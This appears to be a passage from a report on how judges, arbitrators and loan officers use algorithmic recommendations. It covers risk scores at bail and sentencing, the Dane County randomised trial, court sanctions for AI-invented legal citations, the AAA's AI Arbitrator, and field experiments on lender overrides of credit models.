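One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite covered six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, and found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73. Another covered nine sentencing tools and found values from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75. If we pair someone who had the predicted outcome with someone who didn't, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 ranks the two in the wrong order about three times in ten. Such a tool is informative but still makes many errors that a judge could correct.

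The AUC is more useful than plain accuracy when few people reoffend. If only 5% do, a tool that predicts nobody will is right 95% of the time but gives the judge no useful information. But the AUC only measures how well a tool ranks people. Someone still has to decide how high a score must be to justify cash bail or prison, and a lower cut-off flags more future offenders but also means restricting more people who would have done no harm.

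Studies usually count a new arrest or conviction as reoffending, although many crimes go unreported and some places have more police than others. Records of missed court dates are more reliable because the court keeps them itself. None of the tools uses race, but Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones, so adding points for youth can raise their scores more on average.

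### What the law lets a judge do with a score

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court set conditions for using a risk score at sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. He argued that he could not challenge their accuracy because the company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret.

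The court upheld his sentence but ruled that judges may not use such scores to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. Judges may consider a score when deciding, for example, whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, as long as it is not the deciding factor. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must carry warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.

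These conditions keep decision authority with the judge, but they are hard to enforce. A judge who was swayed by a high score can still cite the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's record, which would support almost any sentence. An appeal court cannot tell from those reasons whether the sentence would have been shorter without the score. A randomised trial can measure how a score affects decisions on average, and Dane County ran one on bail decisions.

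### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, staff calculated the PSA for every eligible case but gave the court a printout only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence as cases arrived, so the split was effectively random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of the total.

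The trial mostly tested one person, although some accounts of it refer to "judges". Greiner and colleagues report that Jason Hanson, a court commissioner, held the overwhelming majority of the hearings, and Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) also describes a single judge. More cases make the estimate of how Hanson used the tool more precise, but they don't show how other judges would have used it.

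In a 2024 preprint of the same paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues give the counts behind this table.

| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the tool's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool recommended cash bail and the court imposed it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Tool recommended a signature bond and the court granted it | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
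| Court imposed cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Showing judges the score increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, so the score had more effect on which defendants had to pay than on how many did.

The Harvard Gazette reports that the judge rejected the AI's recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases. That figure matches the rate of disagreement in cases where the score was withheld, so the judge had no recommendation to reject. When Hanson or a colleague could see the recommendation, they decided against it in 24.5% of cases.

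### Outcomes that nobody can see

To find out whether the changed decisions were better, researchers need to know what each defendant would have done if released without paying. They can observe this only for people who got a signature bond. If someone had to post cash bail and then stayed out of trouble, the bail may have been unnecessary, or it may have worked. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it complicates comparisons between judges and algorithms.

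Randomisation makes it possible to measure the difference in unnecessary cash bail between the two groups, even though nobody can identify any individual defendant who faced it. Chance determined which cases came with a printout, so the groups should contain about the same share of people who would commit no new crime after a signature bond. If more of these people get signature bonds in one group, fewer of them must be facing cash bail there.

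The counts in Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, an earlier analysis of the trial, show how this works:

- Without the score, 211 of 943 defendants got a signature bond and went on to a new crime, while 494 got one and did not.
- With the score, the corresponding numbers were 202 and 503 of 948.

With the score, releases followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of cases. The share of cases in which harmless people received signature bonds rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by about 0.7 points. The total error rate was therefore a little under two points lower, but with samples of this size, the margin of error on that difference is about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for defendants' characteristics, and also found no significant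 change. The trial makes a large improvement unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a modest gain or loss.

The tool never decided alone in the trial, but the data allow a partial comparison between its recommendations and the commissioner's decisions. Replacing the commissioner with the tool would change nothing in cases where they agreed. In 357 cases, the tool recommended cash bail but the commissioner granted a signature bond, so the outcome under a signature bond is known. In another 159 cases, the commissioner required cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows what those defendants would have done after a signature bond. The researchers therefore calculated a range from the best possible result for the tool to the worst.

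Even with that uncertainty, the tool alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge, with no clear difference in releases followed by a new crime. The judge was clearly preferable if one unnecessary cash bail does at least 1.78 times as much harm as one release followed by a new crime. If the two errors are equally bad, the data don't show which was better. Llama 3, an early language model that received the same facts as the PSA, also recommended cash bail too often. Today's models are far stronger, but they would face the same limit if given only those few facts.

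### Why better agreement did not change the results

Greiner, who helped to run the trial, told the Harvard Gazette that the tool seemed to have been set too harshly, and the researchers argued that recalibration could fix this. However, in their summary of the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. A different cut-off would reduce unnecessary cash bail, but it wouldn't make the score better at predicting who will miss court.

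The full trial confirmed that the printout influenced decisions. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the court had the printout and 58% when it did not. But 28% of defendants in the printout group were linked to a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference small enough to be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

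Danser and colleagues offer a second explanation, unrelated to the tool. They estimate that the court's bail decision could change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If that is right, even perfect predictions could not have reduced crime much through bail decisions, although they could still have spared many people an unnecessary payment or jail stay. The researchers call both explanations their best guesses.

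The printout's one clear benefit was consistency. According to the interim report by Greiner and colleagues, the type and amount of bail varied less among defendants whose scores the court could see. This has some value to defendants even when it doesn't reduce crime, because the outcome depends less on what a commissioner notices in a hearing that typically lasts three to seven minutes.

### Better predictions and worse overrides

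Other research suggests that a stronger algorithm could improve on judges considerably. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on bail cases and simulated what would have happened if courts had followed it. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, courts had assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency, so the researchers could use the defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how some of those jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the team tested a range of assumptions.

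In the simulation, following the model could reduce crime, which here mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk people facing serious ones. Even a model that only imitated the judges' past decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that inconsistency caused many of their errors.

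These gains don't contradict the Dane County results, because the model was more sophisticated than the PSA and the simulation assumed that courts would follow the model's recommendations. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with fewer assumptions about judges' goals. Replacing judges only in the kinds of case where they made systematic mistakes still improved the results, but the benefit of replacing them in every case depended on how heavily each kind of error was weighted.

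Judges who can overrule an algorithm may lose the gains it offers. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and these judges mostly did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they reacted less to striking events.

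The researchers collected further details from case reports to find out what the better judges had noticed. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were much less likely to release defendants when the case involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult victim. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. Both groups used facts that the algorithm did not have, but only the better judges chose useful ones. The sample included only 62 judges, so if the 10% figure applies to it, the evidence about skilled overriding comes from about six people.

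Overrides in sentencing can also reflect aims other than accuracy. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Judges often departed from its recommendations and tended to be lenient with young defendants, even though youth raises the risk of reoffending. Many people think a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime.

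Other departures in Virginia are harder to defend. Race also predicted when judges would deviate, with longer sentences for Black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that always following the tool would have shortened sentences and sent fewer people to prison, but slightly increased reoffending. That estimate is tentative because they assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as free people with the same score.

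### Blind deference or wasted advice?

The evidence so far gives little support to critics' fear that judges will follow risk scores blindly. In Dane County, the court saw 335 recommendations for cash bail and rejected 162 of them. In Virginia, the tool's influence on sentences declined over time, when it would have risen if judges had been growing more dependent on it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise found no sign that judges were using the scores as a substitute for thinking. Supporters of risk scores have the opposite fear, that judges will ignore good advice.

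However, the Dane County figures may understate the tool's influence. Hanson told the researchers that as he became familiar with the PSA, he could partly guess the scores he had not been given. If those guesses affected his decisions, the tool also influenced the cases without a printout, which made the two groups look more alike.

Officials interviewed in the interim report by Greiner and colleagues ignored some parts of the printout and valued others. Hanson looked first at the score for missing court and the record behind it, then at whether another case was pending, then at the score for new crime. He paid little attention to the violence flag and noted that the tool's definition of violence seemed to cover a shove but not firing a gun into a building. He also paid less attention to the recommendation than to the scores, and suspected that it reflected a hurried debate about community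 standards.

Judges who reviewed bail later in a case could also see the printouts, but few looked. Nicholas McNamara, one of the few who did, used the scores and the underlying records but largely disregarded the flag and the recommendation. For both McNamara and Hanson, much of the printout's value came from the facts staff had gathered. Hanson acknowledged that the staff had more information and more time to search than he did. A study that only counts how often judges follow a recommendation would not measure this kind of help.

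Hanson also believed that the tool had improved his decisions. When a researcher asked what he would say if it turned out to have no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail, he replied, "I'd be astonished." The final report found no effect on any of the three. A court that judged a tool like this by its judges' opinions would have reached the wrong conclusion.

The harm from ignoring a tool's advice depends on how good the advice is. In Dane County, following every recommendation would have meant more unnecessary cash bail, so the court lost little by rejecting many of them. In the setting that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied, most judges made decisions worse by overriding the algorithm. A court therefore needs to compare its tool's recommendations with its judges' decisions before it encourages judges to follow the scores more often or to rely on their own judgment.

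Simple comparisons of results before and after a court adopts a tool can't provide that test. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 observational studies and found that risk assessment was associated with somewhat less imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Other changes made at the same time can cause such bias. Around the time Dane County introduced the PSA, for example, it also shortened the wait for a first hearing, cut back on routine drug tests and began sending text reminders of court dates. Without a randomised comparison group, researchers could have attributed any improvement from those changes to the tool.

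The evidence that judges don't blindly defer to risk scores may not apply to newer AI systems. The judges in these studies saw a few numbers, a short record and a recommendation whose origins they could question. A language model could present the same prediction with several paragraphs of fluent reasons about the individual defendant, which a busy commissioner might find much harder to reject.

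## Who answers for AI used in legal work and judgments?

Language models came into the courts mainly through lawyers, who use them to find precedents and draft arguments. A lawyer who signs a court filing answers for everything in it, whatever tool or person produced the text. This rule is older than AI and already covered solicitors who relied on a trainee's work. The High Court of Justice compared relying on AI to relying on a trainee in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the leading English ruling on the use of AI for legal research.

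Under the ruling, lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as an official database of judgments, before relying on them. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on AI research done by someone else. The judges doubted that it makes much difference to tell a chatbot to answer only if it is sure.

### From *Mata* to *Ayinde*

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in New York in 2023. A lawyer filed material written by ChatGPT, and neither the opposing lawyer nor the court could find seven of the cases it cited. When the judge ordered copies, the lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise the cases and filed the result. The judge called the legal analysis in it "gibberish" and fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

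*Ayinde* began as a homeless man's claim against a London council. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. One carried the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. After the council's solicitor pointed this out, Forey drafted a reply that dismissed the citations as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered Forey and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

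Forey denied using AI for her research, but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without recognising them. The High Court said that either she had knowingly cited fake cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Both would be contempt of court. The court referred her to her regulator but decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and there were open questions about her supervision.

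The court heard a second case alongside hers, an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank. The claimant's side had relied on 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had copied it into a witness statement without checking it. One invented decision was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers, which helped persuade the High Court that the solicitor had not meant to deceive anyone. The court still referred the solicitor to his regulator.

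English courts can respond to false citations with public criticism, an order to pay costs, dismissal of the case or a referral to the lawyer's regulator. Contempt can lead to two years in prison, but only if the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true. The High Court expects courts to usually refer careless lawyers to their regulator, and considers public criticism alone too weak in all but exceptional cases.

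Several people often handle a filing before it reaches a judge, and courts look at what each person did. In *Ayinde*, the High Court cleared a paralegal who had passed on messages and followed instructions, but referred her supervisor to the regulator because he did too little after the council's warning. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway.

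### Have the penalties worked?

Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). About two-thirds of the cases are American, partly because US court records are easier to search. In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee's tracker reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

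The heaviest penalties now far exceed the one in *Mata*. In April 2026, Alabama's Supreme Court ordered a lawyer to pay $17,200, restricted the lawyer's future filings and referred the lawyer to the state bar. An Ontario lawyer had to pay the provincial law society $31,150 in costs. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called this the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opponents who had uncovered them. Ending a case as a sanction can also hurt a client who never saw the brief.

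Most penalties are much smaller. Among 50 decisions that Charlotin lists from 22 April to 6 May 2026, 28 concerned people representing themselves, and the database records no fine for any of them. Another 18 concerned lawyers, and nine of those entries show a monetary penalty, with a median of $2,500.

Quarterly counts of new cases have begun to fall, but the latest counts will probably grow because courts and volunteers report many decisions late. According to Robert, Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. These add up to 1,390, and the other 944 cases in the database are from earlier years. The database held only about 712 cases when 2025 ended, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions during 2026.

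Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools for the decline. The timing fits that explanation better than deterrence, because courts had been fining lawyers since 2023 and the number of cases still rose sharply in 2025. Fines also can do little to deter people who represent themselves, since they rarely face one and may never have heard of *Mata*. Some lawyers have surely become more careful, but nobody has separated that effect from the improvement in the tools.

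A fall in invented cases also doesn't prove that filings have become more accurate, because a filing can misdescribe real cases. Checking that a case exists takes seconds, but somebody has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. He corrected the brief by removing the quotation marks, but left its inaccurate account of the cases, which were real. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

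Paying for a specialist product doesn't satisfy a lawyer's duty to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found errors in 17% to 33% of answers from leading legal research tools. Current products are probably better, but the spring 2026 entries in Charlotin's database still include filings prepared with LexisNexis and CoCounsel. Some lawyers use AI almost by accident. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior English prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court in 2026, apparently taken from an AI answer to an ordinary internet search.

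### Court orders that had skipped review

Judges have made the same mistakes. In 2025 two US federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew orders after litigants pointed out errors. The orders misquoted state law, named people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

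Both judges explained themselves in letters to the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile information from the case record. The court then published an early draft before the usual review by several lawyers, ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that the release of the draft was "human error", according to TribLive. Neals had already banned AI from research and drafting, but only by word of mouth, Fox News reports.

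These letters explain how the drafts got past the staff's checks. They are less reassuring about the judges' own part, since an order gets its force from the judge who issues it. Grassley similarly argued in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* that a judge can no more blame an intern than a lawyer can blame a paralegal.

Judge Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, with each cited case printed and attached. Judge Neals has put his ban on AI in writing for clerks and interns and added further levels of review. Wingate's rule is stronger because it would catch an invented case whether or not anyone admitted to using AI. A ban helps only if staff obey it, and Neals's intern broke the unwritten one.

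Higher courts can also undo a decision. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court order in a case where Charlotin's database links both the prosecutor and the judge to false citations. It also barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. In April, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. Invented authorities make such cases easy to spot, but Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone would detect excessive reliance on AI in a decision without such obvious errors.

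### What may a judge delegate?

Courts agree in their guidance that judges must decide cases themselves, but differ on how judges may use AI in the work that leads up to a decision. England's judicial guidance of April 2025, which the High Court summarised in *Ayinde*, described AI as a poor way to find law that the user can't verify independently, but accepted it as a reminder of material that a judge would recognise as correct. It also advised against using public chatbots for legal analysis because their reasoning was unconvincing.

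The interim guidance that US federal courts issued in July 2025 allows judges and staff to use and experiment with AI, and suggests that they consider whether to disclose that use. In December 2023, Canada's Federal Court promised not to use AI to make judgments or orders without first consulting the public.

Private arbitrators, whom the parties to a dispute appoint instead of going to court, can face stricter rules on disclosure. The American Arbitration Association instructs them to exercise independent judgment, verify what AI produces and tell the parties which tools they used, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. Disclosure matters because a party who doesn't know that AI helped write a decision has less reason to look for the kinds of error AI makes.

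The English objection to AI analysis will weaken as models improve, and they have already improved a great deal since April 2025. A court that still wants judges to do their own analysis will need a reason that doesn't depend on how well AI does it.

### An arbitrator who starts from a draft

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) offers a process in which AI analyzes the dispute and writes the first draft of the decision. It launched its "AI Arbitrator" in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The service now also covers commercial disputes, and both parties must agree to use it. The division of work below follows the AAA's *AI Arbitrator*.

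| Stage | AI | Parties | Human arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summarises the claims, evidence and law | File their material and correct the summaries | – |
| Overview of the case | Summarises each side's position and the key issues, with a timeline | Comment on the summaries | Considers the parties' comments |
| Key issues | Summarises and then analyses each issue | Do not see the analysis | Edits the summaries and comments on the analysis |
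| Award | Drafts a proposed award | See only the final version | Revises, finalises and issues the award |

Each side knows its own case, so the parties can point out when a summary of the facts leaves something out. They can't check the AI's analysis in the same way, and if it misreads a clause about delays, only the arbitrator can correct the error before the award. Parties don't normally see a human arbitrator's drafts either, but an arbitrator reviewing an AI's draft may be unfamiliar with the kinds of mistakes it makes.

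The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* stresses that the human arbitrator, who has full authority to rewrite the award, remains responsible for it. But by that stage the AI has summarised the evidence, analysed the issues and proposed an outcome, so the arbitrator is left to approve its work. An arbitrator under time pressure could accept a plausible draft much as a loan officer accepts a score. The AAA could test for this by asking arbitrators to record a provisional decision before they see the AI's analysis, then comparing it with the draft and the final award.

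The results the AAA has published so far offer little evidence about speed and none about accuracy, because they don't include the number of completed cases or how often arbitrators changed a draft. The AAA's website cites early results in which disputes ended 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) already quotes almost the same savings, but reports that the service had not produced an award by March 2026. The AAA had earlier forecast a larger cut in time of 40–50%, from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government.

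In other arbitrations, parties may find out only afterwards that the arbitrator used AI. According to Bloomberg Government, *LaPaglia v. Valve* was the first court case over whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has delegated the job to it. The AAA's service avoids part of that dispute because both sides accept the AI's role in advance.

### Must a judge be human?

In Posner and Saran's test on a simulated war crimes appeal, GPT-4o followed precedent, whereas sympathy for the defendant had swayed federal judges. A defender of human judging could argue that sympathy sometimes alerts judges to a rule that works badly, and that law improves when they act on such doubts. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a supreme court, but less so for an ordinary appeal, where the parties are entitled to expect the court to apply the existing rule.

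However, a simulated appeal leaves out much of a judge's work. The facts are given in writing, and nobody has to decide which of two witnesses is lying. Quinn Emanuel reports that many practitioners doubt AI because they regard judging credibility and reaching a just outcome as human skills. The AAA avoids this problem, without solving it, by restricting AI to disputes decided on documents. Better models may eventually assess testimony well, but an experiment on a written appeal can't show that.

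Other objections would remain even if AI made fewer errors than any judge. One is that a court owes the losing side an explanation that an appeal court can examine. Language models write fluent explanations, but these may not reflect what produced the answer. Judges can also give reasons that hide their real motives, as the debate over risk scores in sentencing shows, but they can be held to those reasons in later cases and disciplined for giving false ones. A company that supplies a model can answer for how well the model works, but it holds no judicial office.

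The objection from legitimacy depends heavily on consent. Two construction firms that choose AI-assisted arbitration could each have insisted on the ordinary procedure, but a criminal defendant has no such choice. The state can take away the defendant's freedom only through officials the public has authorised to do so, and greater accuracy would not give a machine that authority. Good results in commercial arbitration would therefore be weak evidence for using the same arrangement in a criminal court.

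People also have an interest in being heard by another person, whether or not it changes the result, and AI can take that away. In a 2026 English assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked it for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. A victim's statement lets the court hear from the person who suffered the harm, and one written by a machine defeats that purpose even if it is more moving and every fact in it is right.

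The main reply is that many people currently get no hearing, or get one too late for it to be of much use. A builder who is owed £3,000 will not spend £4,000 to recover it, so the realistic alternative to a decision drafted by AI may be to write off the debt. The AAA makes a version of this argument when it says that disputes are often expensive because the process is hard to navigate. A small firm can also go bankrupt while it waits for a payment that it is eventually awarded.

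Consistency is another advantage, because the outcome of a claim shouldn't depend on which judge is available. But a single model can repeat the same misreading of the law in every case it handles. Human judges disagree with one another, which is unfair to some litigants but brings errors to the attention of appeal courts.

For small civil claims, a right to a fresh hearing could meet many of these objections. Suppose a decision drafted by AI costs £200, a human hearing costs £2,000 and one loser in five asks for a hearing. The average cost is £200 + 0.2 × £2,000 = £600, less than a third of the cost of hearing every case. The human judge would have to start from the evidence without seeing the AI's draft, or the second decision might simply repeat the first. Asking for a hearing would also have to be easy, because someone who couldn't afford a lawyer may not realise that the first decision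 was wrong.

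## What do loan officers and advisers add to an algorithm's recommendation?

A loan officer who reads an algorithm's recommendation is in much the same position as an arbitrator who starts from an AI draft, except that the lender later learns whether the borrower repaid. Lending has therefore produced some of the best field evidence on human discretion. Almost all of that evidence concerns predictive models that score applicants, not language models or AI agents.

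### From a score to a loan

Lending software typically estimates the chance that an applicant will default, and the lender decides how much risk to accept. Suppose a loan earns £3,000 if the borrower repays and loses £12,000 if the borrower defaults. If the chance of default is *p*, the expected profit is (1 − *p*) × £3,000 − *p* × £12,000, which is positive only when *p* is below a cut-off of 20%.

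Applicants near the cut-off are the easiest to misjudge, so the lender might automatically approve those with a risk of default below 10%, refuse those above 30% and refer everyone in between to an officer. Suppose the software puts a baker's risk at 24% and recommends refusal. The officer phones her and learns that she has just signed a contract to supply a hospital. The officer lowers the estimate to 15%, overrides the refusal and records the contract as the reason. The loan has an expected profit of £750 if the officer's estimate is right, but an expected loss of £600 if the software's is. After a few years and many loans, a manager can use the recorded reasons to check whether overrides based on new contracts have made money.

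Lenders combine scores with officers' judgment in different ways. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) describes a large American bank whose officers interviewed each applicant and could adjust the internal score, but had to justify any departure from the bank's usual practice. Risk managers monitored the overrides. European lenders also have a legal reason to give officers a real say, because the EU's top court treats a decision that draws strongly on a score as automated (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, *Crediting Humans*, 2025).

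### What a conversation reveals

Bankers would call the hospital contract soft information, meaning information that is not in the file but that an officer learns from a conversation, a visit or a borrower's reputation. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes examples from the notes of loan officers at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. One officer wrote that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another found that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation, which was now finished. A third asked a colleague who had dealt with the borrower's spouse, and heard that the couple were generally credible.

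Others can't easily verify any of this. The daughters may change their minds, and an officer who wants to approve a loan can find favorable details to record.

### Letting lenders adjust the machine's figure

The largest randomised test of discretion in lending involved suppliers that lend to their business customers by letting them pay later. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, whose neural network scores these customers and recommends a credit line for each. Many suppliers had internal rules that limited how far their staff could depart from the recommendation. From the end of November 2018, a random half of 428 lenders had an on-screen slider that moved the credit line up or down, with instructions to use it to apply their expertise and private information.

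Among lenders with the slider, departures from the machine's figure rose by 18% more than among the others, and late payment by customers fell by 13% more. These lenders did not lend more in total, but made many small cuts and a few large increases, and moved credit from the safest customers to some with lower scores.

The improvement came only from private firms with no social media accounts. When a customer was a public company or had an online presence, lenders with the slider did no better than those without it, probably because the model already had most of the information they knew. When several suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider made late payment worse. But lenders with the slider also saw a much larger rise in orders, so they may have knowingly accepted some late payment to win sales.

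Costello and colleagues followed payments for only two months and did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare. Costello also sat on the scoring company's advisory board. The lenders without a slider still had some freedom to depart from the recommendation, so the experiment compares more discretion with less and doesn't show how the model would have done alone.

### Disagreeing in the right cases

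Another field experiment compared people and software working together with each working alone. In *The Power of Disagreement* (2026), Lu, Wang and Zhang had evaluators judge loan applications first by themselves and then again after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. The evaluators saw either a little or a lot of information about the applicant, with or without the algorithm's reasons. The final decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

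Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview with Lu, describes the evaluators as people who were encouraged to question the AI, but the variable in the study was the information on the screen. Lu said that following the algorithm was sensible in most cases and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. The gains came from a fairly small number of corrections, which mainly prevented qualified borrowers from being wrongly refused.

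The evaluators were best at spotting errors when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict one another. For example, software might recommend refusing a loan while listing a long record of prompt repayment among its main reasons. Such a contradiction is evidence of an error, so it can justify overriding the recommendation even when the reviewer has no information the system lacks.

According to Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made the joint decisions less valuable when evaluators had little information and more valuable when they had a lot. Lu and Zhang found something similar in *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), an experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Providing both more information and explanations significantly reduced defaults, but neither alone allowed people to improve on the machine. Explanations seem to be useful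 mainly to people with enough information to check them.

### When officers add profit

At the Chinese company that Chen and colleagues studied, officers made the lending decisions until 2020, and an AI system then decided alone until mid-2023, when the company brought officers back. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults. It also wanted to reach businesses whose files contained less useful data. The AI now examines more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly chosen officer then interviews the applicant online for about 30 minutes, makes the decision and writes down the reasons.

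Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. In about 61% of them, the officer had overruled the AI's recommendation to refuse. The average profit was CNY 13,153 per loan, compared with an estimated CNY 12,109 if the company had followed the AI. But officers reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans. The table shows some circumstances associated with better or worse results, with the effects converted into yuan.

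| Circumstance | Share of loans | Change in the officer's contribution per CNY 100,000 lent |
|---|---|---|
| Notes mention support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +460 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +440 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +220 |
| Officer decided during the busiest hours | 25.6% | −230 |
| Officer asked for data the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −480 |
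| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | 41.1% | −700 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | 5.0% | −1,000 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1,470 |

Sharing a hometown with a borrower seems to have made officers more lenient rather than better informed. Chen and colleagues attribute the result in the last row of the table to algorithm aversion, because officers knew the AI was better at complicated cases but still adjusted its figures.

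The average gain of about CNY 1,000 per loan is less certain than these patterns because nobody observed what would have happened under the AI's terms. The researchers assumed that borrowers would have defaulted just as often, and that money from refused applications would have earned the average interest rate elsewhere. Officers approved credit lines about 27% larger than the AI recommended, and the larger amounts explain most of the difference in profit. An AI system allowed to lend more might have earned some of that extra profit too. Generous lending was also unusually safe for this company, which nearly always recovers the principal, sometimes by contacting a borrower's relatives and business associates to apply social pressure.

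### When the machine decides alone

A large American car lender tested full automation by randomly assigning about two million applications to either its underwriters or a machine, which together made about 140,000 loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams found in *Rise of the Machines* (2021) that the machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable. Their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower.

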